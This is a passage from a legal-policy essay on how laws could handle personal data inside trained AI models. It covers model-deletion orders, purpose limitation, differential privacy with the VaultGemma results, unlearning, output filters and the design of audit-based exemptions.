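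| Meta, its own decision, 2021 | Not part of the decision | Delete those of more than a billion people | Keep |
| Alipay, South Korean order, 2025 | Not part of the announced order | None involved | Destroy |
| OkCupid, US settlement, 2026 | No deletion in the announced terms | No deletion in the announced terms | No deletion in the announced terms |

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. Between 2017 and 2019 it combined millions of faces from users' pictures with public datasets to develop face recognition, which it used in the app and sold to businesses. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused it of deceiving users about face recognition and about deleting their pictures. The FTC's order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) points out. So Everalbum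 could not keep a model by arguing that most of the training data came from elsewhere.

In November 2021 Meta did the reverse. Pesenti, its vice president for AI, announced in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (2021) that Facebook would stop recognizing people in pictures and delete their templates. No regulator had ordered this. Meta kept DeepFace, the underlying software, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). In terms of the race app example, Meta deleted the equivalent of the firm's gallery and kept the equivalent of the developer's weights. It could no longer look people up, but it could still use the software to make new templates from photographs. It also did not rule out using face recognition in future products (Techdirt, *Surprising, But Important*).

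In January 2025 South Korea's regulator, the PIPC, ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money for their App Store purchases. Apple had commissioned the model, and Alipay built it using data on about 40 million users that the payment service Kakao Pay had sent. The PIPC also imposed financial penalties on Kakao Pay and Apple. The case concerned rules on sending personal data abroad, so the regulator could hold each company responsible for its part without deciding what any of them had intended. In June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to the sanctions against it, Edaily reports.

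American regulators did not use the same remedy against the dating site OkCupid. In 2014 OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai nearly three million user photographs, contrary to its own privacy policy and with no limits on their use. The FTC's settlement, announced in March 2026, bars OkCupid and its affiliate from misrepresenting how and why they use personal data. Clarifai, which the agency did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the photographs. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai had by then held the data for almost twelve years, and it did not disclose how long the models had been in use.

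An order like the one against Everalbum would be severe for the developer of a general model, who could lose years of work because of a small part of the training data. If the developer had published the weights, people who had downloaded them, like the man on the train, would still have their copies.

### Reading purpose from documents and design

Supporters of purpose tests can reply that courts regularly infer intent from documents, marketing and design. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that companies offering file-sharing software could be liable for their users' copyright infringement. The evidence included internal messages and advertising aimed at former users of Napster, a service that courts had effectively shut down. The ruling added to the Sony decision on video recorders, because the software's lawful uses did not protect companies that had promoted the unlawful one.

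Evidence of this kind exists in AI cases too. Everalbum sold face recognition to businesses, so it could hardly deny what the technology was for. Clarifai's founder wrote to OkCupid in 2014 that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". The email proves that he wanted the data, but on its own it doesn't establish what "this" was.

The method would also work for the firm with the race app. A gallery of names has little use except to attach a name to a face, and the firm would explain the service in its advertisements. The man's upload shows what he wanted, if the firm kept a record of it.

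The same evidence supports opposite conclusions about the developer's intent. A license that forbids identifying people suggests that the developer did not want this use, but also that the developer foresaw it. Face-matching tests could be meant to check the model's safety or to help sell it. The developer may have left names in its captions because users want pictures of famous actors, or because removing names from billions of captions is a lot of work. Either way, the names probably helped the model learn to tell people apart.

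A court would also have to decide whether a developer loses the exemption only when identification is the model's main purpose, or whenever it is one of the purposes. Under the first rule, a model with many uses would almost always qualify for the exemption, because identification is a small part of what people do with it. Under the second, a developer could lose its exemption over one slide in a sales presentation, while a competitor that marketed an equally capable model more carefully would keep its own.

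## Can an exemption be tied to technical conditions?

A legislature could keep a purpose test but grant the exemption only if the developer shows with evidence that its model fits the stated purpose. The company with the drawing model would have to show that the model draws runners but does not readily reproduce photographs of them or help people identify them.

### Purpose limitation for models

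*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes that a purpose should stay attached to a trained model as well as to the data. In the paper's example, a hospital trains a model to detect depression from the voices of psychiatric patients who volunteered for research. If the recordings and the model are anonymous, the GDPR does not stop the hospital from selling the model to an insurer, which could run it on people who phone its hotline. The GDPR would apply to those calls, but applicants often have to consent if they want insurance.

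Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. Under the first, a machine learning model may be "trained, used and transferred" only for the purposes for which its training data was originally collected. Under the second, anyone who trains a model on a dataset must "prove the purposes for which the data set X was originally collected", and must train and use the model only for those purposes. Limiting use to the original purposes is stricter than the GDPR, which also permits later purposes that are compatible with them. When they restate the rules on the project's website, they word the second more loosely and require only compatibility.

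A developer would have to follow these steps:

1. It checks that the purpose of the data matches the purpose of the planned model.
2. Before training, it assesses what else people could use the model for, including uses it does not intend.
3. If any of those uses is high-risk, it registers the model with a public authority.
4. If it also wants to publish the weights of such a model, it waits for the authority's decision. The authority can insist on "hosted access", which lets people send queries to the model without receiving the weights.

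The model's stated purpose binds anyone who later uses, changes or republishes it. The second step adds capability to a purpose rule, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not specify how to measure it. An audit catalog, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), comes closer to doing so. When a company relies on consent for a specific purpose, the catalog requires documents showing that the model uses the data only for that purpose. It also requires an assessment of the risk that the model discloses training data. The EDPB likewise has regulators judge a claim of anonymity from the developer's documentation, including evidence that the model resists attacks.

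Web data fits the two rules badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers assemble training data for purposes that nobody specified at collection. Funta and Kohlenz make a similar point about shops' customer records in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*. The race organizers posted the runner's photograph to show people the race. A strict reading of that purpose rules out the drawing model, however harmless it is. If a regulator describes the purpose more broadly, as letting the public see who ran, a face search engine might qualify too. Biega and Finck (2021) are more hopeful about limits of this kind in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, and show that many systems could work with much less data. Using less data would reduce the number of photographs but would not settle what each one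 was for.

A technical condition would also have to cover people outside the training data. In the hospital example, the model could protect every patient in that data perfectly and still diagnose other people.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is attractive to a legislature because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose *D* and *D′* are two training datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results:

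P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the chance of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance added to that limit.

To do this, the software calculates how each training example would change the weights and caps the size of that change. It then adds up the changes from a large batch of examples, adds random noise to the total, and uses the result to adjust the weights.

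Suppose a model trained without the running club's page would produce the runner's phone number in one of every 10 million replies. The table shows the highest chance of a reply containing the number that the guarantee allows if the page is in the training data, ignoring δ.

| ε | Largest increase (e^ε) | Highest chance with her page included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 in 10 million |
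| 2 | 7.4 times | 7.4 in 10 million |
| 8 | 2,981 times | About 1 in 3,400 |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | About 89% |

These are worst cases, and a real model may leak far less. But a developer could truthfully advertise "differential privacy" with an ε of 16, so a law would have to set a maximum ε.

*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes two properties that matter for such a law. The first is that nothing anyone later does with the result can weaken the guarantee, so it survives the release of the weights and the invention of new attacks. It does not cover new data, such as photographs of the runner that a stranger uses for fine-tuning. The second is that ε values add up. If a developer trains five models on the same data, each with an ε of 2, the total is 10 and the largest increase is about 22,000 times. A separate limit for each model would not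 limit the total.

### One record or one person

The guarantee protects a single record, but a person may appear in many. If the runner's number is in *k* records, removing each one can change the chance by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all of them can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε).

Differential privacy can protect a text less when it appears in the training data more than once. Google trained its language model VaultGemma with differential privacy, and the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. But Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the repeats as separate records. For a page sampled seven times, the guarantee allows the chance of a given output to rise by a factor of up to e^14, or about 1.2 million. A chance of one in 10 million could rise to about 12 percent.

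Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, a Google blog post, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. When it is clear which data belongs to which user, they recommend protecting all of a user's data together rather than each sequence separately. A hospital could do that because it knows which recordings belong to which patient. The drawing company does not know which of its photographs show the runner, and would have to run face recognition on all of them to find out.

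### What VaultGemma cost in quality

At its release in September 2025, Google's VaultGemma was the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. It has one billion weights, about a seventieth as many as Llama 3.1 70B. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used it as evidence that the method works at production scale. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists no successor among its posts from late March to early October 2026.

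Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data, giving it the first 50 tokens of each and comparing its output with the next 50. Google found no exact or near matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorized some text. But VaultGemma answered only 11.2 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8 percent for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

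VaultGemma also makes more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had several models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, scored 39.1 percent, although those Wikipedia articles did not yet exist when its training ended.

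In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-2 on invented facts. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those it saw 60 times in each of 15 rounds of training. That is good news for a person whose phone number is on one page, but the models often write something false in place of what they failed to learn, and a false statement about a named person can also hurt her.

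Differential privacy does little about recognition or inference. A model can learn from millions of faces how to tell people apart without depending much on any one of them. The hospital's model would also still work on people who weren't in its training data.

Developers also have cheaper techniques, which differ in what they change:

| Technique | Memorized training data | Recognition of new faces | Inference about people | After release of the weights |
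|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Much less of what recurs often | Little effect | Little effect | Still works |
| Filtering personal details | Less of what the filter finds | May weaken the link between names and faces | Little effect on the skill | Still works, but users can add data |
| Blurring faces | Fewer copies of faces | May weaken it | Little effect from text | Fine-tuning can teach faces again |
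| Unlearning | May hide data without removing it | Can target chosen people | Little effect on the skill | Fine-tuning can bring data back |
| Refusals and output filters | Blocks some copies | Blocks some requests | Blocks some requests | Users can remove or bypass them |

### Cleaning the data before training

The Enron results suggest that removing duplicates works best for people whose details recur often, and Makhlouf and colleagues recommend that developers minimize repeated personal information. This can conflict with quality, because developers such as Google deliberately repeat documents from better sources. A model can also learn the runner's face from thirty different photographs online, even if developers remove duplicates.

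Filtering can remove a detail completely, but only if software finds it. Subramani and colleagues built detectors that flagged about 1.28 million strings in the Pile as ordinary US phone numbers, and estimate that only about 280,000 were real. One false alarm was 2147483647, a common number in programming that begins with a Dallas area code. A developer using this filter would delete about a million harmless numbers. Subramani and colleagues did not measure how many real numbers the detectors missed. Tools based on language models do slightly better but are too slow for datasets of this size.

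Removing private details from images requires finding text as well as faces. In *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work on images mostly hid faces and ignored written details, such as a name on a medical scan. They trained a model to find such text, and it scored above 0.9 out of 1 for accuracy in nearly all their tests. However, they used software to print fake details onto the pictures, and a name on a creased race bib may be harder to find. They also did not test what a model trained on the masked pictures would still memorize.

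Of these measures, only blurring removes the material a model needs to learn faces in general. It may partly explain why SAM matches faces so poorly, though nobody has tested this. But a model trained only on blurred faces would probably draw runners with blurred faces, so blurring is better suited to models that outline objects than to models that draw people. Neither blurring nor filtering stops a language model from inferring from someone's writing that she is a teacher.

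### Unlearning

If a developer learns of a problem with some of the data after training, the reliable remedy is to retrain the model without that data. One older method divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that only the model trained on the affected part needs retraining. According to *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), such exact methods do not scale to large language models. Developers therefore use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights of the trained model.

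This can extend to a model's ability to recognize a chosen person. In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP for a few minutes so that it treated a person's name like the words "a person", or treated every picture of her face like an average face. Faces were much harder to erase than names because angles and lighting vary. To erase the runner's face, the developer would also need photographs of her. Hintersdorf and colleagues judged success with a single attack, the name-guessing test they had designed earlier.

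Recent audits of unlearning are discouraging. *Measure, Don't Optimize* reports that a model can stop giving an answer while retaining the knowledge, and that brief fine-tuning can bring the answer back. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compared eleven methods and found none that did all four of these things: make the model forget the data, preserve its other abilities, resist membership inference and give users evidence of deletion. The paper's own method adds a signal that auditors can check and hides it from ordinary users when the model answers. Anyone who has the weights could presumably skip the hiding step.

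*Position* (2025) lists six ways unlearning could help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, including protection against attacks on confidential data, but also identifies open research questions. For now, a law could accept unlearning as one precaution among others, but should not treat a developer's statement that it has "unlearned" someone as proof.

### Refusals and output filters

Refusals and filters take little effort to add and can prevent much casual misuse. They can also cover recognition and inference, at least when the request is obvious and the user does not split it into harmless-looking steps.

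A separate filter does not change the model's weights. Refusal training changes them, but it mainly teaches the model when to decline, and the knowledge can remain. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep the filter on and update it. Once the developer publishes the weights, a user can leave out the filter or fine-tune the refusals away. An exemption that accepted output controls as sufficient would therefore need to end, or require new evidence, when the developer releases the weights. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's hosted access would keep these controls in place, but would also prevent researchers from examining the weights freely.

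### What a passed test proves

If a test makes *n* random attempts to extract data and none succeeds, we can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For Google's million passages, that limit is three in a million. VaultGemma's dataset holds about 13 trillion tokens, or 12.7 billion sequences, so even if the sample was representative, the test alone could have missed about 38,000 memorized sequences. Google also has a mathematical guarantee, but most developers would have only the test.

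The calculation also applies only to the attack that the testers used, and a different prompt or a short fine-tuning run might succeed where that attack failed. Sarmasarkar (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, therefore describes an audit as a tool for proving a claim of unlearning false. A developer cannot use a passed test as proof that the claim is true.

Even a passed test can be meaningless if the comparison is poorly chosen. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) compared unlearned models with models retrained from scratch without the data, and none of the approximate methods it tested met all its criteria. It warns that an attack doing no better than chance is not evidence of forgetting until the retrained model has been used to establish the chance level.

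Retrained models are an imperfect standard too, because changing only the batch size can make two of them differ. For this reason, a Google test described in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) measures whether an unlearned model is closer to a retrained model or to the original one. Only one of the tested unlearning methods passed, though the researchers used simplified versions. Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, points out that Google has not yet validated the test on large language models.

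### Who would test, and for how long a pass would count

The developer knows its training data best but has the most to lose from a bad test result. An outside auditor is more independent but needs access to that data and perhaps a retrained model for comparison, which can cost as much to train as the original. A public authority could set the tests and check a sample of the results. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want an authority to decide what a model's purpose is, because a provider could falsely claim a low-risk purpose.

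The law would also need a standard. For phone numbers, it could specify what the attacker knows, how many attempts are allowed, and how much more often the attack may succeed for people in the training data than for similar people outside it. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat partial leaks, since Subramani and colleagues found that models reproduced area codes about five times as often as whole phone numbers. Tests for faces would need to use private individuals, or the results might only reflect how much the model has learned about celebrities.

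A strict standard for recognition could disqualify most models trained on captioned pictures, including those whose developers only wanted image search. A legislature might reasonably require strong evidence about memorization, which the developer can reduce, and address recognition more through rules for deployers and users.

A passing test result would need an expiry date, because attacks improve while published weights stay the same. A regulator could require a new test every year and after any major new attack. The developer could withdraw a hosted model that failed, but copies of a published model would stay in use, so a published model's first test would have to leave a larger margin for future attacks.

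### Three ways to write the condition

A legislature could *presume that the developer qualifies* if its stated purpose is harmless, until someone shows that the model readily reproduces people's data or identifies them. The developer would then have to disprove the evidence, fix the model or lose the exemption. This design would cost small developers the least, since most of them would never face a challenge. But it relies on outsiders to find problems, and they rarely have the training data and may find the evidence only after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. It could also discourage developers from publishing their own tests, unless the law gave them credit for it.

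The law could instead *make the exemption conditional on passing a test*. Because there is no model to test until training ends, the law would have to grant a provisional exemption for training and make it permanent only if the model passed before release. It would also have to specify what happens if the model fails, such as retraining or deletion.

Cost is the most serious problem with this design. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 specialized chips, and according to its model card, *VaultGemma 1B*, private training requires such hardware because of the extra computation. If passing in practice meant training this way, large companies could comply but a university laboratory might not be able to. Exempting small developers from testing altogether would be a mistake, because a model that a running club trains on 200 photographs of its members may copy them more readily than a general model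 would. A public testing service with simple standard tests would be fairer, and the law could reserve expensive audits for models with many users or published weights.

The third option is to *attach duties to the weights*, so that everyone who receives them must respect the stated purpose and keep the required safeguards. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal works this way. The EDPB already expects a company that deploys someone else's model containing personal data to make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. But such duties mostly burden people who intend to comply. A small laboratory would have to read the conditions, check the model's history and perhaps test it, while a man who wants to name a stranger can ignore all of this on his own computer. The duties would still reach the firm that built the race app, which has customers and a business to lose and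 would not be bound by a condition imposed only on the developer.
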